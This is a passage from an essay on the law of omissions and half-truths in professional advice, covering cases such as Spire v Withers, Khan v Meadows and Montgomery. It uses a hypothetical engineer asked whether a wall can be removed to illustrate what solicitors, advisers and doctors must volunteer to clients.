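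This is nearly the opposite of Carson's view of the tax adviser. Carson thinks a duty to inform can turn silence into deception, while the Court held that even a legal duty to disclose doesn't automatically make silence misleading under this rule. But the Court was interpreting the wording of one rule, not deciding what investors would actually infer. It noted that another law makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the documents they file when they offer shares, and that regulators can still punish companies that break the reporting rule.

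### Is a bare "yes" a half-truth?

Unlike the child who kept quiet about the cake, the engineer did make a statement, so this isn't a pure omission. But it isn't obviously a half-truth either. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, and the seller in the Queens case had started a list, which an engineer who says "yes" hasn't done.

Whether leaving out a risk is deceptive depends largely on what the answer was about. "Yes" was the whole truth if "Can this wall come out?" was a question about load, but it covered only part of the subject if the question was whether to go ahead with the work. Adding "it carries no load" may help the engineer by showing which question they were answering, so a bare "yes" is riskier in that respect.

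What the engineer knew about the owner's understanding can also matter. In the New York case *Orchard Hotel LLC v D.A.B. Group LLC*, a lender said that money for a building contract was available, which was true at the time. But the builder alleged that the lender knew the builder took this to cover the whole length of the contract, and knew the money wouldn't be available for that long. The court held that these allegations were enough to support a claim that the statement was a half-truth.

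By that reasoning, the engineer's "yes" is more clearly a partial answer if the owner has just said, "I've hired a sledgehammer for Saturday." The engineer then knows that the owner is asking whether it is safe to start, however the question is worded. If the owner had said they were writing an essay on how old buildings stand up, the same "yes" would have left out nothing they needed.

The rule about half-truths may also give the engineer a reason to say less. Suppose the engineer had replied, "Yes, but there'll be a lot of dust." The engineer has started to list the hazards but, like the seller in Queens, has named a minor one and left out the one that matters. An engineer worried only about being sued for a half-truth might decide not to mention the dust.

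## When must a professional mention what the client did not ask about?

English law has developed much of its answer to this question since *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1964 case about a bank reference. According to isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, a firm of advertising agents had placed orders for a company and would have to pay for them if the company didn't, so the agents' bank asked the company's bank whether the company was sound. The company's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility", and the agents relied on it and lost a substantial sum.

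The House of Lords decided that someone who answers carelessly can owe compensation to a person who relied on the answer, even if the two have no contract. The bank escaped because of its disclaimer. In a passage that the Privy Council in *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company Limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970) later quoted, Lord Reid said that a reasonable person who knows that someone is relying on their skill has three options:

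- They can keep silent or decline to answer.
- They can answer with a clear qualification, saying that they accept no responsibility or haven't given the matter the thought or inquiry that a careful answer would need.
- They can simply answer.

Anyone who chooses the third, Lord Reid thought, accepts some responsibility for answering carefully.

The engineer who said, "Yes, it carries no load," took the third of Lord Reid's three options, which is to answer without qualification. Adding "I checked only the load" would have been closer to the second, which is to answer with a qualification. The words that cancel an implicature can therefore also limit the speaker's legal responsibility. But the engineer's answer was careful and correct, and Lord Reid's options don't settle whether someone who answers one question carefully is also responsible for matters the answer left out.

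In a 1970 case, a policyholder asked his insurance company whether a related company was a safe investment. The insurer said it was, and he lost his money. Three of the five judges held that the insurer owed him only an honest answer, because it wasn't in the business of giving investment advice and hadn't claimed any skill at it. They read Lord Reid's words as covering only people who advise for a living or claim a similar skill. Lord Reid himself and the other dissenting judge thought that any business that gives considered advice "without any warning or qualification" has to take reasonable care over it.

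Both sides agreed that casual advice on a social occasion doesn't create a duty of reasonable care. An engineer who said the same thing about the wall at a dinner party would probably owe the owner only honesty, but one who came to inspect it would owe reasonable care on either view.

Judges have to decide what the adviser should have done or said and, if the adviser failed to do so, which of the client's losses the adviser must pay for. Lady Justice Carr kept these two questions separate in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Spire Property Development LLP v Withers LLP* (2022).

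### What a hired adviser has to volunteer

Most of the detailed rules on the first question come from claims against solicitors. A client hires a solicitor under an agreement called a retainer, and the solicitor's duty is limited to the tasks in it. But Carr explained that every retainer also implies a duty to give advice "reasonably incidental" to those tasks.

What counts as incidental depends on the client and the work involved. Solicitors must volunteer more to inexperienced or vulnerable clients than to sophisticated ones. Courts are unlikely to find that a solicitor should have taken expensive extra steps that nobody asked for, and they may consider how much the client was paying.

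Solicitors who notice a risk to the client while doing their work must tell the client. The judge in *Credit Lyonnais v Russell Jones & Walker* (2002) compared them to a dentist who is treating one tooth, notices that the next one needs attention, and should tell the patient. Carr noted that a solicitor who does the same isn't doing extra work or going beyond the client's instructions. A later judge added that this duty arises only in obvious cases, where the risk has a "close and strong nexus" with the work.

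Solicitors don't have to look for risks outside the work they agreed to do. In *Minkin v Landsberg* (2015), the Court of Appeal approved the *Credit Lyonnais* rule but found that a solicitor hired to put an agreed divorce settlement into proper form didn't have to advise on whether it was a good settlement. In *Lyons v Fox Williams* (2018), a client complained that his solicitors hadn't advised him on disability insurance policies that his employers had taken out for him. To do so, the solicitors would have had to study the policies and do some legal research, and the court held that they had no duty to investigate areas they hadn't been asked to deal with, however useful the results might have been.

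These rules affect how much a client can learn from a solicitor's silence. A duty to report known risks makes solicitors more likely to mention those that fall slightly outside the question, but it doesn't make them more likely to know about the risks in the first place. A client in the same position as the one in *Lyons* could have a solicitor who followed every rule and still learn almost nothing about the insurance from the solicitor's silence.

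### The cables under the chapel

People often ask questions of professionals they haven't hired or no longer employ. Without a retainer, the adviser's duty depends on what lawyers call an assumption of responsibility. Someone who undertakes to answer a question takes on a duty of care in answering it, even if unpaid. Judges decide how far that responsibility extends by asking what the messages between the two people would reasonably have meant at the time.

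*Spire* was a dispute about a few emails. In November 2012, two property companies under common ownership bought neighbouring listed buildings in Fulham, the King's Chapel for £7.8 million and the King's Library for £34 million. The solicitors Withers handled the purchases. In 2013, the developers discovered three extra-high-voltage electricity cables under both sites, which they would have to move to build as planned.

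Barnaby Joy, who dealt with legal matters for the developers, rang Hannah Robinson at Withers on 2 January 2014 to ask what the firm's searches had revealed. On 13 January, he wrote that if the cables had been laid without permission, perhaps the developers could ask for them to be moved "NOT at our expense". Robinson replied on 16 January that utility companies have statutory rights to lay cables, so the property's title documents wouldn't necessarily mention them, but she didn't comment on who would pay to move them.

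On 28 January, Joy sent three numbered questions:

1. Shouldn't the sellers have revealed the cable when they answered enquiries before the sale?
2. Could Robinson "elaborate slightly" on the statutory rights? Did they mean that the electricity company could have laid the cable without any legal permission from the owners?
3. If there was some legal document about the cable, as there surely must have been, why hadn't it come to light?

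He added that the developers had to decide how to approach the electricity company, that her thoughts "on the above" would be very helpful, and that being well prepared would improve their chances of getting the cable moved.

Robinson answered on 3 February, using the same numbers. She explained that an electricity company can acquire a wayleave, a right to keep a line on someone else's land, by agreement or through a statutory procedure. Wayleaves don't have to be registered, so an earlier owner might have granted one without the sellers knowing. She didn't mention what the developers could do about the cables.

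Joy thanked her within the hour. Later that day, he forwarded her email to colleagues with the comment, "Seems we may well be stuck with it from a legal perspective".

The developers probably weren't bound by an existing wayleave for the electricity cables. A wayleave agreed by an earlier owner would have ended when the developers bought the land. A statutory one would have lasted for a fixed period, usually 15 years, and the trial judge found that it would probably have expired in about May 2003 unless someone had renewed it. If no wayleave was in force, the developers could have served notice on the electricity company to remove the cables. The judge thought the company would then have applied for a new wayleave and, if it got one, would have had to pay compensation. The developers never claimed any compensation and changed their building plans instead.

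At trial, Judge Pelling awarded them just under £1.5 million for losing the chance of that compensation. He held that Withers had taken on a duty of care by giving an "unqualified substantive answer" to a request for advice. Robinson hadn't read the Electricity Act and had relied on practice notes. Joy testified that he took her reply as unequivocal advice that "there was nowhere else to go with it", and the judge thought this interpretation was reasonable.

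### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

The Court of Appeal reversed this part of the decision in July 2022. Withers accepted that it had to take care over the questions it answered, so the court only had to decide whether Withers had also taken on a duty to advise about remedies against the electricity company.

Carr thought it had not, largely because of how Joy worded his email. He had asked for "thoughts" and wanted Robinson only to "elaborate slightly". A commercial developer would not ask for definitive advice on a valuable legal claim that way. All three questions were about why nobody had found the cables before the purchase, and Robinson's answer to the second explained how the sellers could have been unaware of a wayleave. When Joy asked for her thoughts "on the above", he meant the three questions, and her numbered replies suggested that she was taking responsibility only for answering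 those.

The developers relied on Joy's last paragraph, in which he explained why he wanted the answers. Carr replied that Robinson didn't have to guess how the answers might help. The developers could have had many reasons for wanting to understand, before they approached the electricity company, why nobody had found the cables.

Nobody yet knew when the cables had been laid or on what authority, and Robinson knew that the developers were going to contact the company. The developers were also wealthy and experienced, and had many kinds of specialists around them. Joy had trained as a solicitor. Carr thought Withers was entitled to take such a client's requests at face value.

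Carr accepted that Joy really had taken Robinson's silence about remedies to mean there were none, but held that this conclusion was unreasonable. Neither Joy's nor Robinson's private understanding could change the scope of the duty. Withers had argued that it should win if a competent solicitor could have read the request as narrowly as Robinson did. Carr rejected this because someone who asks for advice should be able to rely on what the messages, reasonably read, suggest the solicitor has taken on.

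### Did the court misread the silence?

The Court of Appeal's reading seems generous to Withers. By Grice's maxim of Quantity, Robinson should have told Joy as much as Joy's purpose required. Joy had said he wanted the cables moved, and two weeks earlier he had said he hoped someone else would pay. Robinson's answer explained how a wayleave begins but not how it ends, so it was of little use to Joy. The developers argued that Robinson had told "only half the story", an argument like those in the American cases on half-truths.

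Of the four judges who considered the emails, Judge Pelling accepted the developers' reading, and Lord Justice Popplewell admitted that he had at one time been attracted to it. He changed his mind partly because he thought Joy's last paragraph could widen the second question only if a narrow answer would have been useless in approaching the electricity company. That test is hard for a client to meet, because almost any accurate answer will be of some use.

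Carr's reliance on Joy's experience is more convincing on who should pay than on whether the cables could stay. Joy had spotted the possible argument about payment and had seen that Robinson didn't respond to it, so he could have asked her directly, whereas the owner of the flat can't ask about asbestos they have never heard of. But Joy didn't know that wayleaves expire, and someone who has spent years in property may not know that. According to Popplewell, the "critical misapprehension" was that if the cables had once been laid lawfully, the electricity company still had the right to keep them there.

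Carr also pointed out that Withers might be liable for failing to find the cables in 2012, which made the emails guarded from the start and remedies a highly sensitive subject. Robinson therefore had a motive to say as little as possible, which is a good reason not to read much into her silence but a weaker reason to expect less of the firm. The developers argued that Withers should have been especially keen to protect them after its earlier mistake, and called it "quite shameful" that the firm relied on not having been asked a specific question. Judge Pelling had found the firm negligent over the 2012 searches and awarded just over £584,000, which Withers didn't challenge on appeal.

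Popplewell thought the developers might have had a better case if they had argued only that Robinson, when explaining the electricity company's rights, should have said that wayleaves are temporary. Given what she knew about Joy's thinking, leaving that out was perhaps "tantamount to advice that they were not temporary". This is close to saying that her silence carried an implicature. But the developers hadn't made this argument, so the court didn't rule on it. They would also have had to show that the information would have changed what they did. When the electricity company said in September 2014 that it couldn't find a wayleave, they didn't go back to Withers for advice.

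The decision lets solicitors answer occasional questions courteously and constructively without fear of being sued, which Carr thought important. If every helpful email made the sender responsible for the whole subject, many solicitors would probably choose the first of Lord Reid's options and decline to answer. Carr advised solicitors to state the limits of their answers, and people who ask informally to think about how far they can rely on the reply. In *Risky Business* (2022), the law firm RPC also advised solicitors to state those limits.

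In a note for Hailsham Chambers, *Spire Property Development LLP & Anor v Withers LLP*, the barrister Tom Stafford suggested that courts might expect solicitors to tell ordinary clients more. Less than two years later, the Court of Appeal considered a claim by an ordinary client.

### A call to a helpline

Carol Miller broke her leg badly on the stairs of a hotel in Turkey on 13 May 2014. Six days later, while she was in hospital in England, she saw a television advertisement for the solicitors Irwin Mitchell and rang their free legal helpline. The adviser, Victoria Halliwell, explained personal injury law in general terms and told her she had three years to bring a claim. Halliwell didn't tell her to notify the tour operator, Lowcostholidays, of the accident.

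The tour operator's insurance policy required it to report accidents immediately. Its staff had heard about the accident but didn't tell the insurer until March 2016, more than 21 months later, and the insurer refused to pay. By then, an infection had led doctors to amputate Miller's lower leg. The tour operator went into administration that July, so she was unlikely to be paid even if she won.

In *Miller v Irwin Mitchell LLP* (2024), Miller argued that Halliwell's advice about the three-year limit implied that there was no rush and nothing else she had to do. The Court of Appeal agreed that the firm owed her a duty of care in the advice it gave, because it was running a legal helpline and expected callers to rely on what they heard. But Lady Justice Andrews held that the duty covered only general, preliminary advice, and that what Halliwell had said about the limit was correct.

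Andrews also rejected the idea that the advice was a reassurance. She added that even if it was, it was true, because Miller didn't need to do anything else at that point to preserve her right to claim. That is correct, but Miller presumably also wanted to be paid. The owner of the flat has the same problem with the lease, since knowing that a wall can be removed safely doesn't help if the landlord can make the owner rebuild it.

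The court had stronger reasons for siding with the firm. The missing advice would matter only if the tour operator knew about the accident, failed to tell its own insurer, against its own interests, and then became insolvent. On 19 May 2014, nobody had particular reason to expect this. It also seemed to be a modest claim for a broken leg, since the amputation was 18 months away.

Miller's inexperience didn't help her much. Andrews said that a non-client's inexperience affects how carefully the solicitor should word the advice and whether it is reasonable to rely on it. Otherwise it helps little in deciding how much the solicitor has to cover. Stafford may still be right about other cases, because the risk to Miller was so remote that a court might have rejected her claim even if she had been a client.

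Andrews accepted that a helpline adviser might sometimes have to volunteer information. For example, if a caller mentions an accident that happened almost three years ago, the adviser may well have to warn them that the time to bring a claim is running out. That risk is serious, close to the subject of the call and obvious from what the caller has said.

She also discussed *Crossan v Ward Bracewell* (1984), in which a driver charged with reckless driving consulted a solicitor but couldn't afford the £50 the solicitor wanted in advance. The solicitor told him that his only options were to pay or to represent himself. The judge held the solicitor liable for not mentioning that the driver's motor insurers might pay for his defence, but not for failing to remind the driver to tell those insurers about the court summons, even though the driver could lose his cover if he didn't tell them.

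Andrews treated the first omission as a plain misstatement, because the solicitor had said there were only two options when he knew of a third. Leaving out the third option made his list false, but he hadn't given any list of the driver's duties under the insurance policy. If the engineer had said, "The only thing to check with this wall is the load," the owner could make a similar complaint about the asbestos.

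Neither *Spire* nor *Miller* settled whether advisers without a retainer also have to give "reasonably incidental" advice. In both cases, the judges thought the missing advice wouldn't have been reasonably incidental anyway. A commentary on Mondaq (2024) suggested that courts may expect more from a helpline that a firm runs for its existing clients, who have more reason to trust it.

### Which losses does the adviser pay for?

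An adviser who has broken a duty doesn't necessarily have to pay for every loss that follows. In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), usually known as SAAMCO, Lord Hoffmann imagined a mountaineer who is worried about his knee before a difficult climb. A doctor examines it carelessly and says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on the climb, which he would have cancelled had he known the truth, and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee.

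The doctor's mistake is a cause of the injury, because without it the mountaineer would have stayed at home. But Lord Hoffmann thought the doctor shouldn't have to pay. The mountaineer had asked about his knee, not about whether to go climbing. If the knee had been as fit as the doctor said, he would have gone on the same climb and had the same accident.

SAAMCO concerned valuers who had overvalued property for lenders. Suppose a valuer carelessly says that a flat is worth £500,000 when it is worth £350,000, and a bank lends £400,000 on it. The borrower stops paying, property prices have fallen, and the bank sells the flat for £200,000. Ignoring interest and costs, the bank has lost £200,000, and it wouldn't have made the loan if it had known the true value. But if the valuation had been correct, the bank would have had £150,000 more security and lost only £50,000. The valuer therefore pays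 £150,000, and the bank bears the other £50,000.

The UK Supreme Court applied the same idea to a real medical case in *Khan v Meadows* (2021). Ms Meadows went to her GP practice in 2006 to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood clotting properly. The practice's blood tests could show only whether she had the disorder, but Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she wasn't a carrier. She later had a son with haemophilia. If she had known she was a carrier, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy.

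Her son also has autism, which is unrelated to haemophilia. Dr Khan accepted liability for the extra costs of the haemophilia but not the autism. According to Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence*, the two sides had agreed figures of £1.6 million for the haemophilia alone and £9 million for both conditions.

All seven judges decided that Dr Khan was liable only for the haemophilia. Lords Hodge and Sales, who wrote the lead judgment, asked what risk the advice was meant to address. Ms Meadows had asked about haemophilia, so the doctor's duty didn't cover risks such as autism that can arise in any pregnancy. They reached the same result by supposing that the advice had been correct and Ms Meadows wasn't a carrier. Her son would then have been born without haemophilia but still with autism.

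This is a different question from what would have happened if the doctor had told her the truth. In that case, she wouldn't have had this son at all, and there would have been no costs from either condition. The test keeps the doctor's words fixed and changes the world to match them. It works the same way for an engineer who carelessly says that a wall carries no load when it does:

| What the adviser wrongly said | What went wrong | Would it have happened if the statement had been true? | Does the adviser pay for it? |
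|---|---|---|---|
| The knee is fit | The knee gives way on the climb | No | Yes |
| The knee is fit | A falling rock hits the climber | Yes | No |
| The mother isn't a carrier | The child has haemophilia | No | Yes |
| The mother isn't a carrier | The child has autism | Yes | No |
| The wall carries no load | The ceiling falls in | No | Yes |
| The wall carries no load | The owner breathes asbestos dust | Yes | No, unless the engineer also had a duty to warn about asbestos |

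The judges in *Khan* agreed on the result but not on the method. Lords Hodge and Sales set out six questions for analysing negligence claims and treated the test in the table as useful in some cases. Lord Burrows didn't find their questions helpful and offered seven of his own, which he thought closer to the traditional approach. He started from the purpose of the advice and used the test only as a cross-check. *Wrongful Birth Revisited* (clinicalnegligence.blog, 2021) explains that he thought it fair for the doctor to bear the risk of haemophilia and for the mother to bear the risk of autism, as any woman considering pregnancy would.

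Lord Leggatt saw the problem as one of causation. He required the loss to be causally connected to the subject of the advice, because it isn't fair to make advisers pay for harm their clients would have suffered even if the advice had been sound. *The Scope of the Duty of Care and Extent of Liability* (2021) argues that it is clearer to treat the scope of a duty and the extent of liability as separate questions.

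The purpose of advice can also increase an adviser's liability. On the same day as *Khan*, the Supreme Court decided *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*. An accounting firm had wrongly told a building society that it could use a particular accounting method for its interest-rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in interest rates. When the mistake was discovered, the society had to get out of the swaps at a large loss. The firm was liable for that loss because the society had wanted the advice to decide whether it could safely use swaps in this way.

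The developers in *Spire* tried to use this reasoning. They argued that Withers had a duty to help get the cables moved because Joy had said he wanted that. Carr replied that the purpose test helps a court decide which losses an adviser must pay for once the adviser has a duty to advise, but doesn't decide what the adviser had to advise on. A client's purpose can therefore matter much less in deciding the scope of that duty than in deciding which losses the adviser must pay for.

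### The engineer's three omissions

The second question is little use to the owner of the flat without the first. The engineer's answer about the load was true, so there is no false statement to correct in the SAAMCO test. The owner therefore has to show that the engineer had a separate duty to mention the asbestos, the lease or the tiles. Most of these cases are about solicitors, and health and safety rules may require more of people who work on buildings, but the principles suggest how a court might approach each omission.

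The owner's best claim is about the asbestos in the plaster, provided the engineer knew about it. The owner hired the engineer to inspect the wall before removing it, which would break the plaster, so the danger is closely connected with the work. A warning would also take only one sentence. Under the *Credit Lyonnais* rule, the engineer would probably have to give it. The engineer would then be liable for the harm from breathing the dust, because the warning was meant to prevent that harm.

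If the engineer did not know what was in the plaster, the owner's claim is much weaker. Taking samples would be an extra investigation, like reading the insurance policies in *Lyons*. The hardest case is an engineer who did not know that this wall contained asbestos but knew that plaster of that age often does. That engineer was arguably aware of a risk, if not of the asbestos itself, and telling the owner to have the plaster tested would have required no extra work.

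The engineer's duty would be narrower if the owner had only sent an email asking, "Does this wall carry any load?" By the reasoning in *Spire*, the engineer could answer only that question, especially if the owner was an experienced builder. But *Spire* was about money, and the solicitor didn't know that her silence was costing the client anything. A court might be less willing to read the question so narrowly if the engineer knew that the owner was about to breathe asbestos.

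The engineer probably has no duty to mention the lease, since advising on it is a lawyer's job. If the owner had mentioned during the visit that the landlord didn't know about the work, the engineer would have had some reason to suggest checking the lease, but a court might still decide that the owner bore that risk.

The loose roof tiles are a hard case because the engineer knew about the danger, but it had nothing to do with the wall. English law generally doesn't require a passer-by to warn a stranger, and the "close and strong nexus" that courts look for seems missing here. But the owner was a client, the engineer noticed the tiles while visiting for that client's work, and a warning would have taken a few seconds. The dentist in *Credit Lyonnais* has to mention the neighbouring tooth, but the engineer who notices the roof is more like a dentist who sees a worrying mole on the patient's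 neck.

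## What does a doctor owe a patient who does not know what to ask?

Doctors have to volunteer more information than most other advisers, but in Britain this duty is fairly recent. In 1985, English law still largely let the medical profession decide which risks a patient should hear about, and a patient who wanted to know more had to ask.

The leading case was the House of Lords' *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985). In 1974, the neurosurgeon Murray Falconer operated on Mrs Sidaway's neck to relieve persistent pain, working within three millimetres of her spinal cord. The operation carried a 1% to 2% risk of damage to a nerve root or the cord. The risk to the cord alone was below 1%, but the operation damaged her cord and left her partly paralysed. Falconer died before the trial, so the judge had to work out from his usual practice what he had probably told her. The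 judge concluded that Falconer had mentioned the risk to the nerve root but not to the cord, and hadn't said that the operation was a matter of choice.

Mrs Sidaway lost. Three of the five Law Lords applied the Bolam test, two of them with exceptions. Under this test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The test is named after a 1957 case about a man who suffered fractures during electric shock treatment at a hospital that made a practice of "saying very little and waiting for questions from the patient". Even Mrs Sidaway's own expert agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have mentioned the risk to the spinal cord.

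Lord Bridge said that a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions about risks truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. Lord Diplock gave the example of a judge as the patient, "a highly educated man of experience" who would want to know everything, and had no doubt that the doctor would tell him if he asked. Lord Diplock saw less reason to volunteer risks to patients who didn't ask, because he thought that hearing about them could only put people off treatment they needed.

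Lord Templeman thought that anyone who knew a surgeon would be working so near the spine could see that something might go wrong, and that Mrs Sidaway could have asked if she wanted details. He added that she could have assumed from Falconer's recommendation of the operation that Falconer considered the dangers remote enough to ignore. The owner of the flat makes much the same inference, which Templeman used to defend the surgeon.

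He also thought that a warning about the nerve root would have made her more alert to danger in general, but it might well have made her less alert. A patient who hears a surgeon name one risk may assume there are no others, as the buyer of the land in Queens could have done.

### Whose view of the risk counts

Lord Scarman agreed that Mrs Sidaway hadn't proved her case, but he didn't think doctors should set the standard for warnings. He preferred the approach of *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court started from an adult's right to decide what happens to their own body. Nobody can exercise that right sensibly without knowing the options and their dangers, so the doctor has to disclose every material risk. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to refuse the treatment, given what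 the doctor knows, or ought to know, about the patient's situation.

Under this test, medical experts still tell the court how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, but they don't decide whether a patient would want to know about the risk.

Scarman thought that the test should ideally be what the particular patient would find significant. He feared that this would be too subjective to work in practice, so he settled for what a reasonable person in the patient's situation would find significant.

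Bridge accepted the logic of *Canterbury* but called the rule impractical. He expected judges to disagree about what a reasonable patient would want to hear, and he worried that patients might give too much weight to a remote risk if a doctor volunteered it. He also noted that only a minority of American states had adopted the rule. Diplock pointed out that North American courts following this approach didn't require surgeons to mention the general dangers of surgery and anaesthetics, apparently because patients already know about them. He doubted that all patients do. If he was right, these courts were letting surgeons stay silent about risks that some patients had never heard of.

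### The good eye

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Nearly 40 years later, an ophthalmic surgeon, Christopher Rogers, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight to it. He operated in August 1984. The right eye didn't improve, and she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, and lost all sight in it.

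Sympathetic ophthalmia happens about once in 14,000 such operations, although there was evidence that Whitaker's old injury made it slightly more likely. According to the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), she questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before surgery, she asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it, and someone wrote in the hospital notes that she was afraid the surgeon would operate on the wrong eye. But she never asked specifically whether operating on her right eye could affect her left. Some doctors testified that only this question would have called for an answer about sympathetic ophthalmia, a view the judges found curious.

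Rogers said it hadn't occurred to him to mention the condition. That makes him more like the engineer who should have thought of asbestos than the one who was hiding it. He could tell from Whitaker's questions what she was afraid of, though she didn't know enough to name the condition.

The court rejected the Bolam test for warnings and added a second limb to the test of material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should reasonably be aware that this particular patient would. The second limb achieves most of what Scarman had thought unworkable, because a court can ask what the doctor had reason to know about the patient without having to establish what the patient was thinking.

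Whitaker kept her award of A$808,564.38. She also had to show that a warning would have made a difference, which was easy in her case. The trial judge had accepted that she would have refused the operation if she had known, as the High Court of Australia recalled in 2001.

### The question Mrs Montgomery didn't ask

Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, with much of the extra weight around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders are too wide to follow.

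Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during labour. In about 70% of such cases, staff can free the baby by pushing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. When a baby's shoulders got stuck during a diabetic mother's labour, the risk of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of a trapped umbilical cord causing brain damage or death was below 0.1%. McLellan thought these risks too small to raise. She also said that if she raised them, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she didn't think was in the mothers' interests.

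Mrs Montgomery had told Dr McLellan more than once that she was worried the baby would be too big. McLellan testified that she would have explained shoulder dystocia if her patient had asked "specifically about exact risks". Instead, McLellan told her she would be able to deliver vaginally and could have a caesarean if difficulties arose. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and it took 12 minutes to free him. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

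Two Scottish courts rejected the claim. They accepted Bridge's rule that a doctor must answer a specific question about risks, but held that general worries about the baby's size didn't count as one. Seven UK Supreme Court judges reversed the decision and found for Mrs Montgomery in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

Lords Kerr and Reed, who wrote the main judgment, called the weight that *Sidaway* gave to a patient's questions "profoundly unsatisfactory". A patient "may not know that there is anything to ask about". The less patients know about their risks, the harder it is for them to ask the question that obliges the doctor to answer, and those who know least can only say that they are worried. The old rule also forced courts to distinguish questions from expressions of concern, though few people do so when talking to a doctor. It also ignored how most patients feel at least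 somewhat intimidated.

They also borrowed a logical objection from the Australian judges. If medical opinion determines which risks a doctor should disclose, it is hard to see why a patient's question should make any difference, since asking doesn't change medical opinion. If the question does matter, the patient's wish to know must count for something, and then it is odd to count it only when the patient has phrased the question correctly.

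The court adopted both parts of the test from *Rogers*. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of any treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. Whether a risk is material cannot be decided by percentage alone. It also depends on factors such as how the injury would affect the patient's life, what the patient hopes to gain and what else is available. Whitaker's risk was more than 1,200 times smaller than Mrs Montgomery's, but both were material.

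The size of a risk also depends on how the doctor describes it. The Scottish courts had considered only the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was tiny. The Supreme Court counted the dystocia itself, an emergency that can also injure the mother. According to guidance from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, 11% of dystocia cases involve heavy bleeding after the birth and 3.8% involve the most severe kind of tear.

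McLellan's strongest reason for not mentioning the risk was that nearly every diabetic patient would choose differently on hearing about it. This became the best evidence against her, because it showed that reasonable patients attach significance to the risk. Her testimony that Mrs Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean if told also helped to prove that the silence had caused the injury.

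If the specialist mentioned shoulder dystocia only to patients who asked about exact risks, other patients could infer nothing about their risk from her silence. A diabetic woman who heard nothing about it still had a 9% to 10% risk, even though the specialist had just told her that she would be able to deliver normally.

### "Some slight risks"

Doctors sometimes hint at a risk without naming it, and the evidence in these cases includes several examples. One doctor in the 1957 case said he told patients that there were "some slight risks" but didn't tell them about "the catastrophe risk". The surgeons in *Sidaway* agreed that they would mention a small chance of untoward consequences and of more pain instead of less. Only one said he would also mention possible weakness in the legs.

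In *Montgomery*, the health board's lawyer suggested to an expert witness for the other side that the doctor could have said the baby was largish and there were risks, but she didn't think it was too big and they should try for a vaginal delivery. The expert said he could go along with that, as long as the doctor then asked, "Are you happy with that decision?"

A patient who heard this would at least know there was something to ask about. But each hint comes with the doctor's verdict on the risk, and the patient may remember only the verdict. "There are risks, but I don't think the baby is so big" could reassure her more than silence would, because it suggests that the doctor has weighed the dangers and found them acceptable. She would also find it hard to say whether she was happy with the decision without knowing the risks.

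This is testimony about what doctors usually said or would have said, which is weaker evidence than recordings of consultations. Witnesses in a negligence case have reason to remember their habits as better than they were. But McLellan and the doctor in the 1957 case described how much they left out, which makes their accounts easier to believe.

### Why a developer gets less

The solicitor who answered the developers' emails about the cables could keep to the three questions she had been asked, but a doctor in her position could not. The most obvious reason is that a patient has more to lose. The developers missed a chance of compensation, while Mrs Sidaway lost the full use of her body. The law has also long given people's control over their bodies a protection it doesn't give their profits. As Scarman pointed out, a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an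 emergency or where the patient is mentally incapable.

Unequal knowledge is a less straightforward reason. Mrs Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and had worked for a pharmaceutical company, and her mother and sister were both GPs, yet she did not ask the right question. The Supreme Court said that it would be a mistake to treat patients as uninformed or unable to understand medicine, now that they can look things up online. This is compatible with its point that patients may not know what to ask, despite the apparent conflict, because a person can be able to understand shoulder dystocia without having heard of it. The developers' representative had the same difficulty with the law on cables, but the court that decided his case was less forgiving.

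The patient's right to decide best explains what a doctor has to say. A doctor can judge which treatment is best for a patient's health, but patients may care about other things, such as their appearance, their work, or avoiding pain even if it means a shorter life. Scarman noted that they may reasonably keep these concerns to themselves. So a doctor who leaves out risks that seem medically unimportant makes part of the patient's decision without knowing what it depends on. The developers also had a right to decide what to do with their land, but their solicitor, unlike a doctor proposing an operation, hadn't recommended a course of action and wasn't asking for their consent to one.

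For the same reason, the material-risk test doesn't fit the engineer well. The asbestos would count as a material risk, since any reasonable person about to break plaster would want to know about it. But the engineer only answered a question and didn't recommend the work. The test also covers only risks of injury that come with the treatment, so it doesn't extend to the lease or the tiles. The dentist who sees a worrying mole on a patient's neck would need a different rule. *Canterbury* may provide one, at least for physicians, since a footnote in *Rogers* records that the American court also recognised a duty to alert patients to bodily abnormalities.

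Even a doctor isn't liable for everything that follows from an incomplete answer. In *Khan v Meadows*, for example, the mother couldn't recover the costs of her son's autism.

### When the doctor may keep quiet

Patients can tell the doctor that they would rather not hear about the risks. Because they chose not to know, they have no reason to take the doctor's silence as reassurance. Doctors may also act without discussing risks in an emergency, for example if the patient is unconscious.

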